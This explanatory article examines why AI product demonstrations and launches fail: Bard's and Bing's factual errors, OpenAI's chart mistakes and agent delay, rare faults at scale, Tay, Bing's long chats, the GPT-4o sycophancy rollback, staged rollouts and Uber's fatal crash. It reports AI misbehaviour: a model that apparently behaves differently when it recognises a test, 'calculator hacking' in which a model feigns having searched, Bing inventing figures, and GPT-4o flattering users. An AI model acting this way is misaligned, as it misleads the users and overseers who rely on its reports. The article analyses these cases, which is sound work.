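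The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. They averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

That drop is real but smaller than simple multiplication predicts. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, so if its failures were scattered at random, it would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did better because it got a few questions wrong nearly every time and the rest right nearly every time.

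If a model this consistent answers a question correctly in rehearsal, it will very probably answer the identical question correctly on stage. Weaker models are less likely to repeat a correct answer. GPT-6 Luna was right on 75% of single tries but got the same question right four times in a row only 61% of the time.

Changing the question after a rehearsal removes much of the rehearsal's benefit. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of questions correctly on all four attempts. If its success on each version of a question had been independent of its success on the others, it would have answered all four versions correctly on every attempt in 77.4% of the groups of four. The actual figure was 80.5%, so success on one version was only a weak sign of success on a close variant. A presenter who rewords a question or points the camera at a slightly different scene is largely running a new test.

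These scores probably understate how well the models handle everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed. People got about 91% of the original questions right on a single try, less than the best models did, but nobody asked them to repeat the questions or try the variants. However, the benchmark measures only whether answers are right, so overloaded servers and lost connections would add further failures.

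Robots that handle objects are much less reliable. For the physical part of RoboDojo, Chen and colleagues tested ten policies on 18 tasks, using three models of two-armed robot and running ten trials per task. They fixed the lighting and camera positions and returned the objects to a recorded layout before each trial. Three people scored every trial without knowing which policy was running. As of July 2026, the best policy, π0.5, completed 12.8% of its 180 trials. Human operators controlling the same robots completed all of theirs, so the hardware was capable of the tasks.

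The average hides large differences between tasks. On one of the robots, π0.5 stacked bowls in six trials out of ten but never plugged in a charger. Across three repeats of the whole evaluation, each retested policy had nearly the same overall success rate, but results for some tasks varied considerably more. A demonstration is usually one run of one task, so an overall average is a poor guide to it. The RoboDojo tasks are also deliberately difficult, and a company preparing a show can choose an easier task and train the robot specifically for it.

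Duration is another difference. A survey also titled *Physical AI* (2026) notes that most robot benchmarks last seconds or minutes, and that reliability over one length of time does not guarantee it over another. In *Habilis-β* (2026), researchers instead had a robot repeat a task, typically for an hour, and counted how often a person had to step in. Small errors can build up, for example when a robot gets stuck and cannot free itself. A three-minute stage act gives such problems little time to develop, so in this respect a show is less demanding than daily work.

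### The work behind each extra nine

Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three, so each added nine cuts failures to a tenth. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that every nine takes about the same work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy thought his five years at Tesla had added two or three more.

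Andrej Karpathy learned from experience to distrust demonstrations. Around 2014, a friend at what is now Waymo took him for a drive around Palo Alto in a self-driving car, and the drive was perfect. He concluded that the technology was nearly ready, but it took many more years. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, one clean run rules out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence.

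Karpathy's claim is a rule of thumb from one industry, and he offered no measurements for it. Patel objected that self-driving engineers had spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models get from their general training. Karpathy was not sure how much they get this way, since language models still make plenty of mistakes. Some models are improving quickly. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 14.3% of single tries and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 6.6%. That is about a third of a nine, though outsiders cannot tell how much work the improvement took.

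Even if Karpathy is right about the engineering, each extra nine of reliability takes about ten times as many runs to verify. By the rule of three, a team needs about 30 runs without a failure to show that a system works at least 90% of the time, 300 for 99% and 3,000 for 99.9%. The physical RoboDojo trials took 202 minutes for 180 runs, including the time to reset the objects. At that pace, 3,000 runs would take about 56 hours, and a single failure would mean the team needed more runs.

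## Time pressure before and during the event

The date of a show is usually fixed, so few teams have time for thousands of trial runs. As the date approaches, staff have less time to check the software and slides, and may miss a mistake they would have caught with another day. On stage, a presenter has a few minutes for each item in front of a waiting audience, so a delay of a few seconds can look like a failure even if the system is working normally.

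### Bard and Bing in February 2023

On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, its rival to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The announcement came a day before a planned Microsoft event, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Employees Criticize CEO For 'Rushed, Botched' Announcement of GPT Competitor Bard*. A Twitter advertisement showed Bard suggesting James Webb Space Telescope discoveries that a parent could tell a nine-year-old about. One of its three suggestions was that the telescope had taken "the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system".

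Astronomers took the first picture of a planet around another star in 2004 with the Very Large Telescope in Chile, as Fortune (2023) explained, so Bard was wrong to credit the Webb telescope. The astronomers Grant Tremblay and Bruce Macintosh objected on Twitter, according to The Verge's *Google’s AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023). Macintosh had photographed such a planet 14 years before the Webb telescope's launch. Reuters and New Scientist were the first to report the mistake.

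The Webb telescope had taken its first picture of a planet outside the solar system the previous September. Macintosh thought NASA's ambiguous press releases might have caused Bard's error, according to *No, That's Wrong*, a PCMag article. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, also made a mistake when correcting Bard, stating that the Chilean telescope discovered the first such planet in 2004. Astronomers had been detecting these planets since the 1990s but had not photographed one until then.

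Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that Wednesday as its shares fell 9% (Olson, 2023, *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*). The wrong answer was probably not the only reason. Google held an event in Paris the same day, and Microsoft had just shown a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot, so investors may have been reacting partly to the new competition.

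Microsoft's demonstration contained more mistakes than Google's advertisement. Independent researcher Dmitri Brereton reviewed Bing's answers in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). A Microsoft executive had asked Bing to summarise a financial report from the clothing company Gap and then compare Gap with its competitor Lululemon.

| Figure | Bing's answer | Company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, operating margin | 5.9% | 4.6%, or 3.9% adjusted |
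| Gap, earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.77, or $0.71 adjusted |
| Gap, expected change in net sales | growth in the low double digits | fall in the mid-single digits |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

Bing also listed a short cord as a drawback of a cordless handheld vacuum cleaner. Brereton later noted that a corded model had the same name, so Bing may have confused the two. That same month, users discovered that Bing behaved erratically in long conversations, but this was a separate problem.

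Brereton told CNBC that he had not been looking for errors at first, according to *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*. He published his list the following Monday, nearly a week after the event. By then Microsoft had received days of good publicity, and its shares had risen around 3% on the day Alphabet's fell.

Little is public about how either company prepared its material. Google's advertisement was recorded, so the company could have checked it before posting it. Google told The Verge that the mistake highlighted the importance of rigorous testing, and that it was starting a programme with outside testers that week. Those testers probably started too late to check the advertisement.

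Brereton calls the Bing demonstration pre-recorded, while Android Authority's *Google's Bard AI stumbles out of the gate* (2023) calls it live. Both could be partly right if the presenters talked live over saved answers. If the answers were saved, Microsoft's staff could have compared them with Gap's report before the event. If Bing generated them live, staff could still have tested the same questions beforehand, though Bing might have worded its answers differently on the day.

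### The charts at the GPT-5 launch

Language models made the mistakes in Google's and Microsoft's material, and people failed to catch them. OpenAI blamed people for both making and missing the errors at its GPT-5 launch on 7 August 2025. During the livestream, presenters showed bar charts comparing the new model with older ones. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that in one chart the bar for 69.1% was the same height as the bar for 30.8%, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. In another chart, about deception by AI models, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the one for 47.4.

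OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave two explanations for the chart errors at the GPT-5 launch, quoted in Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch*. He said that one slide had the right numbers but staff had got the bars wrong overnight, and that another slide had the wrong numbers. The second explanation would fit the deception chart, where a correct bar may have had the wrong label. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, Altman said that people had been "working late and were very tired", and that "a lot comes together for a livestream in the last hours".

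Many viewers wondered whether ChatGPT had drawn the charts. Futurism's *Off the Charts* leaves open whether human error was to blame, and notes that one chart made GPT-5's 52.8 look better than its predecessor's higher score. Ordinary charting software draws each bar in proportion to its number, so a person or program must have set the heights another way. The original files would show how. If Altman is right that GPT-5 did not make the charts, they are not evidence about its abilities. If a model did draw them, the case resembles the Bard advertisement, in which staff did not catch a model's mistake.

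### Ten seconds of silence

OpenAI introduced Dots, AI agents that carry out tasks by operating other software, at its annual DevDay conference in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. Holly Li, who works on OpenAI's products, demonstrated one called Dottie. According to 凤凰网's Chinese record of the keynote, *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), the demonstration was set the day before the launch of a fictional music app. In the script, Dottie had already read the testers' overnight feedback.

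Li phoned Dottie in front of the audience and asked about the previous night's user testing. Landymore (2026), in *New OpenAI Product Fails Spectacularly During Live On-Stage Demo*, reports that Dottie replied "Checking that now" and then said nothing for ten seconds. When Li asked how it was going, Dottie said it was still checking, and Li joked, "I guess Dottie's having a slow morning." The American Bazaar's *OpenAI's new AI agent has a 'slow morning'* (2026) describes the request the same way, but *尴尬时刻：OpenAI全天候智能体dots首次公开演示卡壳* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Li asked Dottie to prepare the app's launch, perhaps confusing the scenario with the request.

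None of these accounts gives a technical cause. A lost connection or a crashed program is possible, although Dottie's second reply shows that at least the voice part was still running. An agent can also be this slow when nothing has broken. To answer a question like Li's, it typically goes through several steps:

1. It turns the speech into text and works out which applications might hold the answer.
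2. It sends a request to each application and waits for a reply. The wait depends on how busy the other company's servers are and how much data they return.
3. It reads what comes back and reasons about it. If something is missing, it sends more requests.
4. It composes an answer and turns it into speech.

A presenter who plans for an AI agent's average response time can still be caught out by a slow run. Suppose the agent makes five requests, one after another. Each usually takes one second, but one in twenty takes eight. The average total is just under seven seconds, which may sound acceptable on stage. But there is a 23% chance that at least one request is slow, which brings the total to at least 12 seconds.

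The model's reasoning also takes time. At the same event, OpenAI announced a faster version of GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, that produces 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, up to eight times the standard speed. The standard version therefore produces around 38 tokens a second and would need about ten seconds to write 375 tokens of reasoning before it answers. Harder questions can take much longer. McGuinness's *OpenAI Dev Day* quotes a warning that some requests to GPT-5 Pro, an older model, may take several minutes.

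Someone at a desk who types a request and goes back to other work would hardly notice a ten-second delay. OpenAI designed its Dots agents for this kind of use, and they carry on with a project between conversations. The journalist Casey Newton tried one and found it highly capable, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Newton's agent drafted an email to a lawyer and helped fill in an insurance form by finding a lease and searching city websites, tasks in which a ten-second delay would have made no difference.

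Using a phone call for the demonstration was part of the problem, because people expect an immediate answer on the phone. A customer who calls a Dot at home will hear the same silence, so being on stage was not the only cause of the pause. But the customer can hang up and wait for a message.

Dottie was slow but, as far as anyone has reported, did not make anything up. Bing answered promptly with invented figures, and its audience was impressed. Companies have a reason to prefer fast answers to accurate ones in a demonstration, because an audience can notice a delay but can't check a profit margin on the spot.

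Being watched might also affect the presenter. In a 1983 review of 241 studies with about 24,000 participants, the psychologists Bond and Titus found that the presence of others makes people slower and less accurate at complex tasks, but accounts for only 0.3% to 3% of the variation in performance in a typical experiment. An effect this small would rarely determine whether a demonstration works, and it can't explain Dottie's silence.

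### Did the deadlines cause the errors?

Successful launches have deadlines too, so a deadline alone explains little. Before DevDay in 2025, OpenAI staff were working on a growing number of projects and often ran three or four tasks at once with the company's coding agent. Willison noted while watching the event that Christina Huang had eight minutes to build a working agent on stage. Huang finished in time, according to Latent Space's *DevDay 2025* (2025).

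Human-reliability research supports the idea that a lack of time leads to errors. HEART, a method that Williams introduced in 1986 for estimating human error in places such as nuclear plants, lets an assessor multiply the normal error rate by up to 11 when there is too little time to detect and correct mistakes. The factor of 11 is an upper limit for industrial work and rests partly on expert judgement, so it may not apply to slides and advertisements.

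Even if time pressure doubled the chance of a mistake, half the mistakes made under pressure would have happened anyway, so the cause of any one mistake would remain uncertain. To show that a deadline caused a particular mistake, an investigator would need evidence that the company planned a check and dropped it for lack of time, or that staff made the mistake in a last-minute rush. Staff accounts, dated drafts and internal reviews could provide this evidence.

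Altman attributed the mistake in the GPT-5 charts to tired people working overnight on the slides. This explanation is believable, but it is also convenient for OpenAI because it clears the model the company was trying to sell. Dated versions of the slides would show whether the charts had been correct the day before.

The evidence that haste caused the mistake in Google's Bard advertisement is mixed. Google employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" on an internal message board, and one, quoted by Business Insider, accused the company of "rushing Bard to market in a panic". In FX Empire's *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad*, the financial analyst Gil Luria also blamed haste. But most of Google's employees had no part in preparing the advertisement, and some were also angry about recent layoffs. Luria was an outsider commenting after the mistake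 was public.

Bove (2023), in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised a release "very soon" only the week before the company announced Bard. According to ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*, people had speculated about a launch in May, but it is unknown whether Google brought the date forward. The article also quotes Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, who said Google had hesitated because it did not think Bard was "really ready for a product yet". This suggests that competition changed the company's mind about launching, but it does not show that anyone skipped a check on the advertisement.

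Checking Bard's claim would have taken a few minutes with a search engine, and even a hurried team can usually spare that. It seems at least as likely that nobody had the job of checking as that the team lacked time. If nobody had that job, a later launch date might not have helped.

The same goes for Bing. After the event, reporters and investors had time to compare its figures with Gap's published report, yet the errors went largely unnoticed for almost a week. Gordon suggests that people trust these programs because they write so fluently. Microsoft's staff may have trusted Bing for the same reason, whether or not they faced a deadline.

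The launch of Dots provides some evidence that companies do not put the date before everything else. Meta had released a similar agent, Muse, three weeks earlier (Wright, 2026, *With Dots, OpenAI Wants You to Stop Being Afraid of Its AI*), so OpenAI had competitive reasons to hurry. Yet *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that, less than 24 hours before announcing Dots, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns about the model's behaviour. OpenAI kept the date and launched Dots with the existing GPT-6 Astra.

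### Precautions for each pressure

The most direct precaution against mistakes in prepared material is a fact-check by someone who did not produce it. The checker compares each claim with its original source, such as Gap's report for Gap's profit margin. The checker would also have needed to look for evidence against Bard's claim, because someone who read only NASA's announcements about the Webb telescope might have believed it. Redrawing each chart from the data exposes a bar of the wrong height.

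Companies can also set a date after which nobody changes the slides, the software or the machine's settings. This would have prevented the overnight mistakes that Altman described, provided the earlier charts were correct. It would also rule out last-minute adjustments to a machine's behaviour, which were a concern at Uber when its self-driving unit was reportedly planning a demonstration ride. The rule needs an exception for removing something or going back to an earlier version that staff have already tested. Otherwise a team that finds a dangerous fault the night before would have to present the faulty version.

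Neither precaution would have prevented the silence Li faced. If an agent is slow, the team can time the request in many rehearsals and plan for the longest wait rather than the average, though even 20 quick rehearsals do not rule out a longer wait on stage. The presenter can make the request early, show something else and come back for the answer, or decide beforehand how long to wait before moving on. Fetching the answer before the show removes most of the wait, but then the audience doesn't see the agent do the work.

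A faster model shortens only the delay that the model causes. If another company's server takes eight seconds to reply, the presenter still has to fill those eight seconds.

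## What happens when a chatbot first meets the public

On stage, Holly Li could choose what to ask Dottie and make a joke when the answer was late. Once a company opens a chatbot to the public, the users choose the questions. The release is still a demonstration, because the company hopes to convince people that the system works, but users now test it for themselves, and many post what they find.

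A newly released chatbot handles far more conversations than it did in testing, so rare faults begin to appear. Some users try to make it misbehave, and others use it in ways that nobody at the company had tried. Running more of the same tests would help with the rare faults, but it would not reveal the failures caused by hostile users or unforeseen uses.

### Rare faults at large scale

Suppose a fault occurs at random in one conversation in a million. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it even once. If the public then holds ten million conversations a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day.

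| Fault occurs once in | Chance of appearing in 10,000 tests | Chance of appearing in 1 million tests | Average appearances per day in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 100 |
| 1 million | 1.0% | 63% | 10 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1 |

By the rule of three, the company would need about three million conversations without a particular fault to show, with 95% confidence, that the fault occurs in fewer than one in a million conversations.

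Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compare typical test sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with public use that can reach billions a day. They point out that this difference in scale causes failures even without distribution shift, so the public would see faults that the testers had not even if both sets of queries came from the same population.

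Jones and colleagues tried to forecast such faults from small tests. They measured how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the model refuses on most attempts. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the set of queries grows, so they could extend the trend to a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That margin is wide, but the forecast still tells developers something when their own tests would have shown no failures. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those people will actually send.

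OpenAI has tried to make pre-release testing more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading program then counted the bad replies. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from real use. This matters because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it.

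Even this method can miss rare faults and underestimate others. Under the researchers' assumptions, an audit of about 700,000 conversations would reliably reveal new kinds of fault only if they occur at least once in 35,000. Their least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At ten million replies a day, that would mean 3,520 cases instead of the predicted 170. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated service and the live one. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

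Some faults are hard to recognise in any single conversation. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins too often. One "little goblin" in an answer looks like a harmless joke, but use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures while training the model in an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, and the habit then spread to other responses. GPT-5.5 had it too, because OpenAI had started training that model before finding the cause. A slight bias in medical or financial advice could escape notice in the same way and do more harm.

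### Users who look for faults

The table treats conversations as if users chose their questions at random, but a hostile user searches for questions that cause trouble and keeps trying. If a query produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, someone who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one. The user can then publish the wording for others to copy, so a fault that occurs once in a million ordinary conversations may become common within hours.

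On Wednesday 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Within a day Tay was posting offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. By Friday Peter Lee, the company's head of research, had apologised for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

Lee also wrote in his blog post that, before releasing Tay, Microsoft had built filters, run user studies with varied groups of people and stress-tested the chatbot under a range of conditions. He blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users, who exploited a weakness in Tay. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse, he wrote, but had made a "critical oversight" about this attack.

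Microsoft also had experience running a chatbot at scale, since about 40 million people in China were using its earlier chatbot, XiaoIce, according to Lee. XiaoIce's popularity showed that a chatbot could please a huge audience, but it was little evidence of how Tay would cope with a group of Twitter users trying to embarrass it. Lee wrote that the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience, which suggests that they concentrated on people who wanted one. Outsiders can't check this because Microsoft did not publish the tests.

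Developers now commonly use "red teams", people who attack a system before its release to find its weaknesses. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company began this work with OpenAI in late summer 2022 on GPT-4, the language model behind Bing's chatbot. A mixed team of experts then attacked Bing itself in many rounds, while other testers looked for shortcomings without hostile intent. Microsoft acknowledged that such work finds particular harms, but users would have "millions of different kinds of conversations".

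### Conversations longer than the testers expected

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of people from a waiting list in February 2023. Some of them talked to it for much longer than a web search takes. During a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, Microsoft said that Bing could become repetitive or answer in an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company thought that long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* called the description of Bing's behaviour "very diplomatic".

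The explanation fits how Bing's chatbot worked. For each reply, the program gave the model the user's new message, Microsoft's standing instructions, search results and the recent conversation. As a chat grew, the conversation could make up more of this input. A language model continues the text it receives, so a strange or hostile exchange made another strange reply more likely. Microsoft published no measurements of how much each cause contributed.

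Microsoft also admitted it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for "social entertainment". It then limited users to five turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day. In the post announcing these limits, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, the company reported that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

Long chats with Microsoft's Bing chatbot were uncommon, but trouble was fairly likely once a chat became long. A few dozen two-hour test chats might have revealed the problem, but even a million five-turn chats would never have reached the conditions that caused it. Microsoft later wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions, although its testers could have held them if asked.

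Microsoft's limits on conversations with Bing kept users away from the conditions in which it behaved badly, but did not fix the model. They also cut off long conversations that were going well, and many users asked for longer conversations to return. Within days, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. By 1 June they had reached 30 per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

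### Faults in the service around the model

A chatbot can also disappoint the public when the language model itself is working. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a group of models under one name, with a program called a router that chose which model answered each request. VentureBeat lists four versions, from "nano" to "pro", and an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. A good router saves time and computing power by sending easy questions to a fast model and difficult ones to a model that reasons longer.

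Part of GPT-5's router, the "autoswitcher", broke on the first day. Sam Altman wrote the next day that it had been down "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had therefore "seemed way dumber". He did not explain how it broke in the post, which Willison (2025) copied to his blog. Such a fault could leave hard questions with a model meant for easy ones. The user would then get a poor answer, with no obvious way to tell why, even if every model performed exactly as it had in testing.

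Altman also said that traffic from software developers had about doubled in 24 hours and that OpenAI had expected "some bumpiness" from releasing so many things at once. The traffic may have contributed to the fault, but he did not say so.

Users had other complaints besides the router. OpenAI had withdrawn older models at the same time, and Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that some users had treated those models as therapists or friends. *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (Axios, 2025) adds that the industry's promises had raised expectations too high. Neither complaint depended on a technical fault, but the withdrawal made the fault's effects worse because dissatisfied users could not go back to a model they knew. Altman promised to let paying users choose the older GPT-4o again.

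Faults in the surrounding software can also be much harder to spot than a broken router. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces weeks of user complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to three changes. One of them, released with the new model Claude Opus 4.7, was an instruction meant to make the model less wordy by limiting it to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the release, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and the instruction lowered the score on one of them by 3%. The company removed it after four days.

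Another of the three changes caused problems only for people who left a session idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when they returned, to reduce computing costs. Because of a bug, it did so on every later turn, so the model kept working without its record of why it had made earlier choices. Code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug.

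Anthropic's staff had partly been using different software from the public. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to the display hid it in most sessions. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. The complaints were also hard to interpret, because some users are always dissatisfied. The company had the same difficulty in August 2025, when users began to complain about the effects of three other faults, which *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains.

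### Releasing in stages

The usual remedy is gradual release, in which a company gives a new system to a small group first and adds users as it finds and fixes problems. Suppose a full release would lead to ten million conversations a day, and a first group of 1% of users holds 100,000. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand would then occur about 100 times a day instead of 10,000. If staff need three days to notice and fix it, it would occur about 300 times in total instead of 30,000.

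Releasing a chatbot to a small group first is less useful for finding rare faults. A fault that affects one conversation in a million would appear in the small group once every ten days on average, so a week's trial has only about an even chance of revealing it. A longer trial would improve those odds but would make everyone else wait.

A small test group can also mislead a company that measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI still released it to everyone over two days. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts or encouraging their anger. OpenAI had no specific test for this before launch, as it admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). People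 often enjoy flattery, so asking more users whether they liked the model might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

Two days after completing the release, OpenAI decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day, which took about 24 hours. A staged release needs a quick way to restore the previous version, and time between stages for slower problems to emerge. For changes that might make its models less capable, Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before the company relies on it.

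Dividing the service into separate groups of servers also limits how far a failure spreads. In an undated incident report, OpenAI says staff accidentally removed a setting that the servers needed to direct requests. About 35% fewer ChatGPT requests succeeded at the worst point, and users' retries temporarily added to the traffic, but servers outside the affected groups kept working.

Some problems appear only when a chatbot is released to everyone. A trial with 1% of users does not test whether the servers can handle full traffic, and a carefully chosen test group may not include anyone like the people who attacked Tay.

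Staged release also has commercial costs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and later to ordinary subscribers. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "Critical" under its own safety rules, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the delay gave businesses time to fix such flaws. The staged release therefore served mainly to help defenders prepare, and only secondarily to test the chatbot.

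Many paying customers resented the wait for ChatGPT-6 Astra. Altman apologised, and OpenAI reset their usage allowances as compensation, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Such resentment helps to explain why companies still launch to everyone at once. A single date probably also brings more publicity, and a company that waits may lose customers to a rival. Running the old and new versions side by side also takes staff and computing power.

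### Who bears the cost of early failures

Some developers argue that public failures are a useful form of testing. Microsoft wrote in its first-week post that building a product like Bing "can't be done solely in the lab", and users did find the trouble with long chats within a week. Microsoft also planned to give the model four times as much source text for questions such as those about financial reports, which Bing had got wrong in its launch demonstration. In 2026, OpenAI staff spent 24 hours studying public feedback on ChatGPT Work and identified four problem areas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it didn't get everything quite right with ChatGPT Work launch*.

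The argument is strongest for uses that a developer could not reasonably have imagined, and weaker if the company already had the means to find the fault. Anthropic measured the harm from its word limits with a broader set of tests that it could have run before the release. OpenAI's own testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update. Microsoft may not have known how people would attack Tay, but it could have expected that somebody on Twitter would try.

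Even when a company can learn something only through a public trial, it gets most of the knowledge while other people suffer much of the harm. Bing's early users had joined a waiting list for an unfinished product, but most people who received the GPT-4o update did not know they were trying anything new, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The company later acknowledged that the chatbot's behaviour after the update could affect mental health and encourage risky actions. People who saw Tay's offensive posts may never have used the chatbot.

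Compensation covers only part of what users lose to faults. Anthropic reset the usage limits of all its subscribers, which restored some of the allowance the faults had used up, but not the time programmers had spent on poor answers.

OpenAI's plan for an optional "alpha" stage would put more of the early risk on people who had agreed to take it. But volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, who may not notice a fault that mainly harms people who use the chatbot while in distress. OpenAI would need to test for such faults separately before opening the chatbot to the rest of the public.

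## Safeguards that were switched off, weakened or never fitted

OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o. A car or robot that is about to hit somebody leaves a second or two, so the protection has to be in place before the run begins. After an accident, people often say that someone had "disabled the safeguards", which can mean any of five things:

- Somebody switched a working safeguard off.
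- Somebody left it on but set it weaker for effect, for instance by letting the machine move faster.
- Nobody ever installed it, although the staff or the spectators may have assumed otherwise.
- It was installed and switched on, but it works only within certain limits, such as a range of speeds, and the machine was outside them.
- A person's attention had replaced it, so safety depended on somebody watching and reacting in time.

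### Why presenters want less protection

False alarms spoil a demonstration. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there once every ten miles on average, and meets a real emergency once every 100,000 miles. On a ten-mile demonstration ride, the chance of at least one false stop is 63%, and the chance of a real emergency is one in 10,000. Switching off the emergency braking would almost certainly improve that ride. But over a million miles, the car would meet about ten real emergencies with no emergency braking.

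Presenters have other reasons to accept less protection. A slow machine is safer because it needs less distance to stop, but it looks dull, which is one reason not to reduce a robot's torque (the turning force of its motors) for a show. Barriers block the audience's view. Optional sensors cost money, and a salesperson may not check whether a particular car has them. A safeguard that is inactive at low speed or low height lets the presenter perform a manoeuvre that it would otherwise interrupt. A human supervisor avoids most of these drawbacks because a person can ignore false alarms and doesn't block the view.

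Engineers can also remove a protection without meaning to, as Meta's staff did when they moved Live AI traffic off its usual servers.

### Uber's fatal road test in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had switched off one safeguard and weakened another. To make up for both, it relied on an employee behind the wheel to pay attention and take over in an emergency. Reporters later linked the weaker braking to a planned demonstration.

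The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving system, with radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

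| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
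| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; system suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | System sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

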